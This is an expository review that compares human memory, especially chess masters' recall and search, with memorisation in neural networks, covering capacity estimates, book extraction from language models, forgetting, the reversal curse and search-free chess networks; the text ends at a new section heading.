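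De Groot, whose recall test made masters' memory famous, also asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. As Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2022) recount in *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, his grandmasters and candidate masters mentioned a similar number of moves, but the grandmasters found better ones, and faster. De Groot saw hardly any difference in how deeply or widely the two groups searched, but differences in how well they understood the position were clear within five seconds. He concluded that knowledge mattered more than search.

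The psychologist Holding objected that de Groot had compared excellent players with very good ones. Candidate masters are already some 600 Elo points above average players, so de Groot could easily have missed a difference in how much players searched. When later researchers included weaker players, they regularly found that stronger players searched more. These findings didn't settle the matter, because in a few studies international masters and grandmasters searched much less than masters did.

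Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet suspected that earlier studies had used positions too easy for grandmasters to need a deep search. They used very complex positions instead, and Chassy and Gobet report that the stronger players then searched much deeper and considered many more possibilities, sometimes ten times as many as players in earlier studies. The psychologist Vasyukova likewise found that highly skilled players examined more variations than weaker ones in difficult positions. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts rely mostly on recognition when the position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when the position is complex and they have time to think.

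I think this is the most plausible reading of the evidence, and it makes de Groot's result easier to understand.

 A grandmaster who hardly searches in an easy position may still be able to search very deeply in a hard one.

Recognition also makes search more effective. Suppose a player has time to examine 64 lines of play. If four moves look worth considering at every turn, the player can see three ply ahead, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If familiarity with the position cuts the candidates to two, the same effort reaches six ply, because 2<sup>6</sup> is also 64. The specialists tested by Bilalić and colleagues searched deeper and considered fewer alternatives in their own openings than in others.

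Leaving moves out saves time only if they aren't worth considering. Something similar may explain the old moves in Chess960. The revised version of *The Memory Premium* adds a laboratory experiment, which suggests that people use memory to pick out the options that deserve careful thought. If so, memory supplies the candidate moves, and the player still has to choose between them.

### Patterns and concepts

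Someone could recognise thousands of patterns, and know a good move for each, without knowing why the moves are good. Whether masters' knowledge is like this depends partly on what they store. Template theory attributes their recall to familiar arrangements of pieces. Other psychologists think that concepts and principles also contribute.

Lane and Chang (2018), in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, tested 79 players' memory for chess positions and their declarative knowledge, which is knowledge people can put into words, such as the principle that a rook belongs behind a passed pawn. They also tested fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They asked the players how much they had studied and played outside tournaments, and counted their tournament games in databases.

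Scores on the tests of chess knowledge and memory correlated at .67, so one statistically accounted for about 45% of the variation in the other. Much of this overlap could reflect experience, since people who play more see more patterns and learn more principles. After Lane and Chang controlled for experience, knowledge still accounted for 16% of the variation in memory, and fluid intelligence for another 13%. They concluded that recall depends on both concepts and the recognition of familiar patterns.

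A defender of template theory could reasonably reply that two people can learn very different amounts from the same number of games, and that the one who learns more principles probably stores more chunks as well. The knowledge test may then be measuring how much a player has learned of every kind. An earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues, which Chassy and Gobet describe, avoids this problem by varying when players received a high-level description of a position. The description improved recall if players received it before they saw the board, but not afterwards. If it had only helped them guess missing pieces, it should have worked either way, so concepts seem to affect how players take in a position.

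In *Understanding our understanding of strategic scenarios*, Linhares and Brum (2007) asked players to pair up chess positions. Experts often matched positions that looked different but played alike. For instance, a rook may threaten mate against a king shut in behind its own pawns, on the left side of the board in one position and on the right in the other. The idea is the same even if no piece stands on the same square in both. Linhares and Brum took these pairings as evidence that experts perceive positions through abstract roles and analogies, which chunks tied to particular squares would not explain.

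In their reply, *They do what they are told to do* (2009), Bilalić and Gobet objected that the instructions had asked for this kind of similarity. The pairings might therefore reflect the instructions and reveal little about how experts normally perceive or store positions. This is a serious problem for the claim about storage, but it matters less for the question of understanding, because a player who can follow such an instruction has to see what two positions have in common beyond the placement of the pieces. Both sides could be partly right, since a master might store the two trapped kings as separate patterns, as the recall of mirrored boards suggests, and still connect both with the same idea.

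### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Memory can also hinder thinking. Psychologists use the German word *Einstellung*, roughly "mental set", for the tendency of a familiar solution to keep people from finding a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested this in *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), using chess problems that had a well-known solution and a better but less familiar one.

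For example, a position might allow a smothered mate, in which White gives up the queen so that a knight can mate a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Most club players know this combination and enjoy playing it. If the position also contains a shorter, plainer mate, they may never look for it.

When the familiar solution was available, even experts solved the problems only about as well as players three standard deviations (600 Elo points) below them. This is three times the loss that specialists suffered outside their own openings, although the two figures come from different tasks. Here the loss came from having too much relevant knowledge. However, stronger players were less prone to the effect, so a larger store of patterns did not make them more rigid.

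Whether players reject a familiar move also depends on how bad it is. In a later experiment, researchers tracked players' eyes while they chose between a familiar move and a better one. When the familiar move was good but not best, the players who chose it, experts included, kept looking at it throughout. The experts who found the best move gradually turned their attention away from the familiar one. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

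## How much can a neural network memorise?

Researchers can estimate a chess master's store of knowledge only from indirect evidence, because they cannot control everything the master sees or read out what the master has stored. With a neural network, they can choose every training example and then measure, in bits, how much information about those examples the trained network holds. Picking one of two equally likely options takes one bit, one of eight takes three, and one of *n* takes log<sub>2</sub> *n*. Memorisation here means holding information about a training example, whether or not the network can recite the example.

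### Labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on 50,000 small photographs, each with one of ten labels such as "cat" or "ship". A network trained with the correct labels classified well over 80% of new photographs correctly. The researchers then replaced every label with one drawn at random. The same kind of network still learned the assigned labels for all 50,000 training photographs, but it classified about a tenth of new photographs correctly, no better than guessing.

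Random labels follow no rule, so the network must have stored them, which takes 50,000 × log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 166,000 bits. These networks also generalised when the labels made sense, even though they had room to memorise them. This counts against a common explanation that networks generalise because they lack the room to memorise everything and so have to find a rule. So showing that a network *could* have memorised its training data does not show that it did.

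### Measuring what a network has kept

The most direct test is exact extraction. A researcher takes a passage from the training data, gives a language model the first part, and checks whether the model continues it word for word. The usual passage is 100 tokens long, with 50 given and 50 to be produced. In the strict version, the model always picks its most probable next token and has to get all 50 right. A more informative version computes the probability of the whole continuation. If *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>100</sub> are the tokens, this is

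*p* = P(*z*<sub>51</sub> | *z*<sub>1</sub> … *z*<sub>50</sub>) × P(*z*<sub>52</sub> | *z*<sub>1</sub> … *z*<sub>51</sub>) × … × P(*z*<sub>100</sub> | *z*<sub>1</sub> … *z*<sub>99</sub>).

The probability that a model produces a full continuation is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token, so it shrinks quickly with length. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% would produce a full 50-token continuation only about once in 200 attempts.

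A model may also continue a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. To measure how often this happens, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages from articles that appeared after its training data ended. The model reproduced the next ten tokens in 7.5% of the training passages, but also in about 1.8% of the new ones, which it could not have memorised. Prediction alone could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the matches in the training passages. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

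Counterfactual memorisation deals with predictability by asking what difference an example made. Researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data, so that some see example *x* and some don't, and then compare the two groups:

mem(*x*) = average score on *x* when training included it − average score on *x* when it did not.

If networks trained on a certain chess position find its best move 90% of the time, and networks not trained on it find the move 30% of the time, the position has a counterfactual memorisation of 0.6. A predictable text, such as a list of numbers counting upwards, would score close to zero. Measuring this requires training many networks, which is too expensive for the largest models.

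John Morris and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), compare a single trained network with a reference. Let *X* be the training data, Θ the process that generates such data, and Θ̂ the trained network. H(*X*) is the number of bits needed to describe the data, and H(*X* | Θ̂) is the number still needed by someone who has the network. Everything the network contains about the data is the difference,

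H(*X*) − H(*X* | Θ̂).

Some of this is knowledge of the process, such as English grammar, which would help with any text. To remove it, Morris and colleagues assume that the process is already known and count only what the network adds:

unintended memorisation = H(*X* | Θ) − H(*X* | Θ, Θ̂).

They call the rest generalisation. Nobody knows the true process behind English text, so in practice a stronger model with much broader training serves as the reference instead. An event with probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to describe. If the reference model gives a master's move in some training game a probability of 1/32, describing the move takes five bits. If the trained network gives it 1/2, describing it takes one bit, so the network holds four bits about that particular game. If the network does no better than the reference, the count of memorised bits is zero.

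Morris and colleagues conclude that extraction does not prove memorisation, since a model can be made to output almost any string. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that extraction is good evidence if the model reproduces training text with higher probability than comparable new text. The two positions are closer than they sound, because both subtract how well a good predictor would do without having seen the passage.

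### Why accuracy may require memorising rare cases

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman uses a version of the counterfactual measure and argues that memorising individual examples can be necessary for good accuracy. His argument starts from the fact that many kinds of data have a long tail, with a few types of case that are very common and a great many so rare that each appears only once in the training data.

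A chess network's training data might contain one example of an odd endgame in which the usual winning plan only draws. One example isn't enough to tell whether it is an error in the data or the only sample of a real type of endgame that will come up again. If the type is real and the network doesn't memorise the example, it will misjudge later endgames of that type. Memorising an error does little harm, because few later positions will resemble it.

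Ignoring one such example does very little harm, but there may be many of them. Suppose there are *n* training examples and a type seen once makes up about 1/*n* of future cases on average. If a fifth of the training examples are one-offs of this kind, their types together make up about *n*/5 × 1/*n* = 20% of future cases. A network that does not memorise one-offs has no basis for its answers in any of these cases.

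Feldman's argument depends on the rare types being hard to predict from the common ones. In chess they are often predictable, because an unusual endgame still follows the rules and a player can calculate it. The argument therefore applies best to arbitrary facts and to systems that have to answer without working things out.

Measurements on text are at least consistent with the argument about which examples networks keep. When Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English web text than it could store, it memorised most about the passages with the rarest words. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised passages contained stretches of other languages, mainly Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model reproduced an entire Japanese passage when given a single token. The data contained no duplicates, so repetition can't explain the memorisation.

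### Filling a network with random data

Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can memorise by training it on data with nothing to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carried 11 bits and each sequence 704, and learning one sequence didn't help the network predict another. Any bits the network saved in describing the data had to come from memorisation.

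They trained small language models for a million steps each on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took the maximum as its capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 sequences. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

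Each parameter took up 16 bits of computer memory but stored only 3.51 bits of data on average. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83 bits. These measurements are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to pack information into the parameters.

On random data, a full network can only spread the same amount of memorised information over more examples. On text, however, it can replace details of single passages with patterns that help with many. In the experiments on web text, memorisation rose until the models were full and then fell. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces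 generalisation. With the largest datasets, the models reproduced training passages no more often than new ones.

However, a network can generalise before its memory is full. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some networks could store well over the whole training set but still generalised at once, apparently because they learned the rule faster than they could memorise the answers. Even larger networks memorised first and generalised later, a delay that researchers call grokking.

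### Why estimates of capacity differ

Song and Ye also measured capacity on random data, and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter. Other recent estimates fall in between.

| Measurement | What the networks stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Sequences of 64 random tokens | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | about 2 |
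| Song and Ye | One random label per example | about 0.78 |

The networks in the top and bottom rows are all transformers, the design behind today's language models, but they were trained very differently. Song and Ye used weight decay, which in their set-up shrank every parameter by a thousandth at each step, so stored information fades unless further training keeps restoring it. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals during training so that it can't rely on any one of them. Both techniques are meant to discourage memorisation. Their training runs lasted fewer than 100,000 steps, compared with a million for the other transformers.

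The task and the scoring differed too. Each example had four random input tokens and one random label, worth 6.8 bits. The network had to tell thousands of inputs apart, but only the label counted towards its score, whereas nearly every token counted for Morris's models. The networks were also tiny, with 5,550 to 20,658 parameters. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time to see how much each contributes, but together they could plausibly explain a gap this large.

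There is direct evidence that training affects how much a network can memorise. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could learn every fact in a set. The facts had the form "Paris, capital of, France", with the last item chosen at random. Each network saw every fact up to 40,000 times, and the researchers searched widely for good training settings. The largest set had 49,920 facts of about 14 bits each, roughly 700,000 bits in total, and fitted into a network with about 321,000 parameters. When the researchers tuned only two of the settings, the required network size grew much faster with the number of facts.

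Capacity also depends on repetition. According to Basareh and colleagues, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's figure of two bits per parameter holds for facts that a network has seen 1,000 times, and it drops to one bit for facts seen 100 times. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that rounding each trained parameter to four bits, which developers do to save memory, cuts capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

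No single capacity per parameter applies to every network, because the estimates also depend on the training method and the kind of data. To argue that a network *cannot* have memorised something, it is safest to use the highest estimate, 3.6 bits per parameter.

### Could a chess network store an answer for every position?

Take a network with 270 million parameters that learned from 528 million chess positions, roughly the dimensions of one that Google DeepMind trained to play without searching ahead. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

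270 million × 3.6 ≈ 0.97 billion bits.

A typical position has about 30 legal moves. If nothing made one move more likely than another, naming the right one would take log<sub>2</sub> 30 ≈ 4.9 bits, and for all the positions

528 million × 4.9 ≈ 2.6 billion bits.

This is 2.7 times the capacity. To hold a separate answer for every position, the network would have to store 9.6 bits per parameter, far more than the networks in any of these experiments stored. It therefore can't be a lookup table for its own training data, let alone for chess as a whole. This conclusion assumes that capacity per parameter stays about the same in a network some 40 times larger than the largest in Morris's table of capacities.

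By this calculation, the network could memorise a great deal. If it used all its capacity for answers, it could store them for about 198 million positions, more than a third of the total. Even at Song and Ye's lower rate, which comes from a task more like this one, it could store answers for about 43 million.

Good moves are also partly predictable, so they take less space to store. Suppose that general knowledge of chess narrows the choice in each position to three equally plausible moves. Picking one of three takes 1.6 bits, so the answers to all 528 million positions would take 0.84 billion bits. They would just fit in the network if the general knowledge itself took up little space. The network could then give the stored answer every time, but two thirds of the information in each answer would come from general knowledge of chess, which would also help in positions that were not in the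 training data.

### Whole books inside language models

Language models have far less capacity relative to their training data. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorised more than a tiny part of its training text.

Storing a 450,000-character novel in a model already trained on English might take about one bit per character. A model with 70 billion parameters would then have room for more than half a million such novels, so whether it contains a particular one depends mostly on how training allocates that capacity.

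How much a language model memorises varies greatly from book to book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books, using overlapping passages of 100 tokens. They counted a continuation as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of producing it. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced only about 0.6% of randomly chosen book passages in its training data, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it regenerated almost the whole text, though the researchers gave it some help starting new chapters. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

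As a check, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training cutoff. They extracted nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations.

The unevenness is probably due to repetition. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, used Llama 3 70B to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens, and found that they could extract more from popular books, which probably occur more often in the training data. Model size alone doesn't explain the differences, since about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% and 6% from models of similar size by DeepSeek and Alibaba.

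Commercial chatbots contain books as well. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered text from four models in use in 2025, including nearly all of two copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their attempts on copyrighted books, however, recovered 10% or less.

A model can also have memorised text that it will practically never reproduce. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, setting the threshold for memorisation with a newer book by the same author that the model could not have seen. The model gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than anything in the newer book, apart from its quotations of older texts. But it could reliably produce only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Producing the least probable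 of the memorised passages would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

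## Where are human and machine memory alike, and where do they differ?

Memorising here means storing something in a form that a person or model can retrieve later, with or without the exact wording. A language model can regenerate most of a Harry Potter novel, and a few people have learned texts of similar length by heart. Both people and models often fail to recall things they have stored. Some of these similarities may arise because the same kind of process is at work in both. Others may be similarities only in behaviour, which give little reason to expect people and models to keep behaving alike when conditions change.

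### Gist and exact wording

People usually remember the meaning of a text but forget its wording. In a 1932 study, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked English readers to retell an unfamiliar Native American story, and their versions became shorter and more conventional. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports that other researchers failed to repeat the study until Bergman and Roediger reproduced its basic findings in 1999.

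With enough work, people can also remember a long text word for word. Seamon, Punjabi and Busch (2010), in *Memorising Milton's Paradise Lost*, tested John Basinger, who began learning the poem at 58 and recited all 10,565 lines nine years later. When he was 74, they read him two lines from the beginning or middle of each of the twelve books and asked for the next ten. He got 88% of the words right without knowing beforehand what the test would be, though he often needed a few extra words as a prompt. He did worst in the middle of Books VII and XI, where he mostly left words out. He altered or added fewer than two words in every ten lines, so he rarely paraphrased.

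Basinger's memory is otherwise ordinary for his age, and he sometimes mislays his keys. He estimated that the poem took him 3,000 to 4,000 hours to learn, or about 15 to 20 words an hour. According to Seamon and colleagues, Basinger, who had worked in theatre, studied the meaning closely and used it to remember the wording, rather than learning by brute rote. However, exact memory doesn't require understanding, since many Muslims who speak no Arabic learn the whole Quran by heart in Arabic.

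Language models also retain more than exact wording. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Whether a question was worded like the article or more naturally made no significant difference. This resembles human memory for gist, but it probably arises differently. A person can grasp the meaning of a sentence on first reading, whereas a network learns by predicting exact words and most likely stores a fact independently of any one wording because its training text states that fact in many ways.

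### How repetition helps

People can learn something from a single presentation. Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, reviews experiments in which people saw a short list of word pairs once and then had to recall one word of a pair when given the other. More repetitions improve memory, but they may not slow forgetting. In *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, listeners recognised more of the sequences they had heard more often, and this advantage stayed the same size at each later test.

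Outside researchers can't control a large language model's training data, so it is harder to say how often a fact must appear there for the model to memorise it. Allen-Zhu and Li controlled the training of their own networks and found that a network stored more when facts were repeated more often. For commercial models, Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough stand-in for exposure.

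Researchers first tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article up to that point and seeing whether it could supply the missing item. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. When asked about the stored facts without seeing the article, it recalled 84.6% of those from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. If page views are a fair guide to exposure, repetition now affects a strong model's ability to recall a fact more than whether it stores the fact.

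People and models behave alike in that repetition helps both, but nothing in these results suggests that it changes a brain in the same way as it changes a model's parameters.

### Fading and overwriting

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, made the first careful measurements of forgetting around 1880, with himself as the only subject. He learned rows of thirteen nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and measured how much less effort it took to learn them again:

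savings = (original effort − relearning effort) / original effort.

If a row took 20 repetitions to learn and 12 to relearn, the savings are 40%. Ebbinghaus's savings were about 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month, so he forgot quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Murre and Dros got similar results when they repeated the experiment with Dros as the subject. He spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them up to 31 days later.

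A neural network does not forget with time alone, because its parameters stay the same unless someone trains it further. It forgets when it learns something else, and then it can forget very fast. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums with a one in them, such as 4 + 1, and then trained it on sums with a two. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* recounts that the network lost the first set of sums. When McCloskey and Cohen tried to match an earlier experiment on people more closely, the network again forgot catastrophically, whereas people forget gradually.

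This happens because each training step reduces the error only on the current examples. If these are all sums with a two, the calculation does not include any increase in error on sums with a one, which depend on the same parameters.

The effect is still easy to produce. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a language model with two million parameters on four tasks in turn, including adding three-digit numbers and sorting digits. Its accuracy on the old tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. The forgetting disappeared when the researchers had the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new one and trained it on those as well.

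This remedy, called replay, needs spare capacity. A model with six million parameters that had already learned from 100 billion tokens of text could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on far less text could improve its Spanish without that loss.

Bigger models in normal development forget much less than the early experiments suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after further training, in almost 30 combinations of model and method. It tracked individual questions, because a model that forgets one American president and learns another keeps the same total score.

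The researchers also corrected for lucky guesses. If a model scores 80% on questions with four options, about 6.7% of its answers are probably lucky guesses. If it scores 70% after further training, it will get about 30% of those questions wrong, so two percentage points of apparent forgetting may be due to chance. After this correction, the measured losses were mostly low to moderate. They were greater for knowledge of culture and tended to be smaller in larger models. Some of the remaining losses may not be true forgetting, since a model can still contain a fact that it no longer produces when asked.

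Part of the forgetting may also have a narrow technical cause. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of it to the parameters a model uses to score possible next words, specifically the parameters for words that rarely occur in the new training text. The usual training method rescales each parameter's updates, so even a tiny gradient can change these parameters a lot. Damping those updates removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion parameters, except in one setting where training was unstable. Human forgetting has no obvious counterpart to this.

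Replay is the closest thing to a shared mechanism. Basinger performed each book of *Paradise Lost* after finishing it, to keep it "alive in repertory" while he learned the next, and he found the last two books, which he had practised least, harder to retrieve. There is also good evidence that the brain replays past experience during rest and decision-making. In both people and networks, going over old material seems to protect it from new learning, though nobody has shown that the protection works the same way in detail in both.

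### Knowing a fact from one end

Suppose a model learns during training that Daphne Barrington, an invented celebrity, directed *A Journey Through Time*. It gives the title when asked what she directed, but may be unable to name her when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

In controlled experiments, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, taught models new facts in one direction and tested them in the other. Models trained in the normal way, by predicting the next word, scored close to zero, even though the training data gave many similar facts in both directions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models understand inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of", and attributes the failure to reverse facts to learning text in one order. When the training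 data included both orders, the difference between the two directions nearly vanished.

Commercial models have a milder form of the problem with recalling facts in reverse, perhaps because the web often states well-known facts in both orders. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed the order. Letting the model reason before answering cut the gap from nine percentage points to two. Calderon and colleagues compare this to recovering a word on the tip of one's tongue with a little effort, but they don't claim that the underlying process is the same.

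They also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the questions were multiple-choice. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Another possible explanation is that a model given "Daphne Barrington" as an option can start from her name and check whether it leads to the film, which requires only the direction it has learned.

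Human memory also has directional effects. *CLAD*, a paper on Chinese word associations, quotes figures showing that 69% of people respond to "canary" with "bird", but only 6% respond to "bird" with "canary". However, "bird" brings many other words to mind, so the gap doesn't show that the link itself runs one way.

Experiments with random word pairs are a better test, and in most of those Kahana reviews, people recalled either word from the other about equally well. But after recalling one word from a list, people are about twice as likely to continue with the next word as with the previous one. A sentence is arguably more like a list than a pair, so the difference between people and models may be smaller than the word-pair experiments suggest.

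People will even infer a reverse link when it hurts their performance. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, taught people which colour pattern to choose when shown an object, and which object to choose when shown a pattern. The correct pairings differed between the two directions. People did worse when one of the options was the partner from the opposite direction, which suggests that they had learned each link both ways despite being taught only one. Pigeons in an earlier version of the experiment showed no such effect.

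Kahana tested each pair twice and found that success in recalling one item from the other almost perfectly predicted success in the reverse direction, which suggests that people store a pair as a single memory. Aenugu and Huber object that some people have better memories and some pairs are easier, which could make recall look symmetrical even if the two links are separate. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* reports that, for words related in meaning, recall can change in one direction without changing in the other. The single-memory account is therefore plausible for arbitrary pairs but doesn't seem to cover all pairs.

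Researchers can largely overcome the reversal curse, at least in small experiments. Coda-Forno and colleagues hid words in the training text and had the model fill them in, which raised accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities to 45% with one method and 86% with another. Accuracy fell back to zero when they never hid the celebrity's name, so the model had to practise producing the name. They then compared the network's internal activity for each fact and its reverse. The two patterns of activity were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with certain other facts. The classifier might have missed a more complicated connection, but the model had most likely learned each fact separately in each direction.

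In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a different recipe to raise a billion-parameter model from near zero to 50%. They regard this as progress towards learning rules instead of single facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results are a reason to check such a model's internals before agreeing, because a model could answer correctly either by learning a rule or by storing a second entry.

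### Single events and general knowledge

A chess player can remember last night's defeat after experiencing it once, but a feeling for rook endgames takes years to develop. Complementary learning systems theory attributes this difference to two parts of the brain. The hippocampus quickly forms memories of single events, called episodic memories, while the neocortex slowly learns what many events have in common. If the neocortex learned each event as quickly as the hippocampus does, new events could wreck its general knowledge, much as training a neural network on sums with a two wrecked its knowledge of sums with a one. The hippocampus therefore stores each event and replays it so that the neocortex can learn from it gradually.

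A language model's parameters resemble the slow system. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that models without an episodic store learn mainly what their current task requires, and so can't make full use of an experience on a different task later. The idea comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but ran straight to the right place when they came back hungry or thirsty.

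One of Lampinen and colleagues' tests used codebooks, each pairing 40 symbols with others. The model saw the complete codebooks in training and also practised encoding messages, but for some codebooks the practice messages never used certain pairs. Afterwards the model could recite those pairs, and it could use them if the codebook was in its prompt, but it almost always failed to encode messages with them from memory. Tests with reversed facts gave the same result.

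The researchers then put the relevant training document back into the prompt, mixed with irrelevant ones, and the model did very well on both tests. They made sure the right document was included, whereas a real system would have to find it. The model also needed training documents that gave it practice in using information from its prompt. Without them, it got only about 12% of the reversed facts right. In mazes, the model had to find objects it had passed but never been sent to. Retrieving old episodes helped, but the model still did much worse than it did on familiar goals.

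A document in the prompt serves some of the same functions as an episodic memory, because it makes one past experience available for a new purpose. This functional similarity is the best supported, and several researchers have also drawn parallels between the mathematics of the two. But the prompt holds an exact copy that another part of the system has supplied, while a person has to recover the event from their own memory, often incompletely.

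### Losing track of the source

Remembering something often includes remembering where it came from, as when chess masters recognise positions from their own games. But people sometimes remember an idea and forget its source, and may then mistake the idea for their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had people take turns naming members of a category, such as kinds of animal. Later they asked each person to recall their own items and to think of new ones. Although told not to repeat other people's items, participants did so both when recalling their own and when thinking of new ones.

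A language model can also present old material as if it were new, but for a different reason. Training on a document changes the model's parameters without recording which document caused the change, so the model has no record of the source to lose. It can say that "To be, or not to be" comes from *Hamlet* because the attribution appears in many texts, and it learns this like any other fact. For a passage whose origin nobody discusses, it may produce a reference that only sounds right. If the document is in the prompt, the model can identify it as the source.

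A neural network may need extra training even to recognise whether something is familiar, which people can do without it. In *What Images are More Memorable to Machines?*, Han, Zhan and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on one task and then separately trained them to distinguish images they had seen from new ones. The result shows that a network can retain traces of images it has seen without being able to identify those images as familiar. The networks also tended to remember complex images best, while people remember simple ones. These were fairly small image networks, so the result doesn't show what today's language models can do.

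| Point | People | Neural networks | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Mostly gist; exact wording with long practice | Some exact passages; many facts that survive rewording | Behaviour |
| Repetition | One presentation can be enough; more help | More exposure helps storage and recall | Behaviour |
| Forgetting | Fast at first, then slower | None while idle; can be sudden during new training | Little |
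| Replay | Going over old material protects it | Training on old or self-generated examples protects it | Probably mechanism, in outline |
| Reversed recall | Good for word pairs; lists favour forward order | Poor if training gave only one order | Behaviour, after special training |
| Single events | Episodic memory, open to new uses | Mainly through documents in the prompt | Function; mechanism uncertain |
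| Source | Often stored, sometimes lost | No label attached in training | Behaviour |

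## Can a network trained only on chess handle positions it has never seen?

Researchers can test a network trained only on chess by removing a whole class of positions from its training data and then seeing how it plays them. A network that had stored only the answers to exact positions would fail on every new position. One that had learned patterns that work only in familiar kinds of position would handle most new positions but fail on the strange ones. People call both memorisation, so the test has to include strange positions to detect the second kind.

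### From an engine's search to a single pass

A conventional chess engine such as Stockfish finds its moves by searching. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play without searching. They had Stockfish score every legal move in about 530 million different positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, or about a second and a half on a typical position.

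In the simplest version of the method, behavioural cloning, each training example pairs a position with the engine's best move. The network receives the position as a string of 77 characters that records the piece on each square, whose turn it is and which castling moves remain possible. In a single pass, it assigns a probability to each of 1,968 conceivable moves, then plays the most probable one without trying any out first.

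Ruoss and colleagues' strongest network estimates the chance of winning after a given move. It runs once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. With 270 million parameters, it reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, but only 2299 against other programs. It also got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

The researchers argue that memorisation can't explain these results. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The overlap was 14.7% for positions from a separate set of test games, but most of the shared positions came from the first few moves. This rules out exact reproduction as the main explanation, and the network is also too small to store its training data as a lookup table. But the test positions came from the same kind of games as the training positions, so the network might still depend on patterns that work only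 in ordinary-looking chess.

### Boards removed from training

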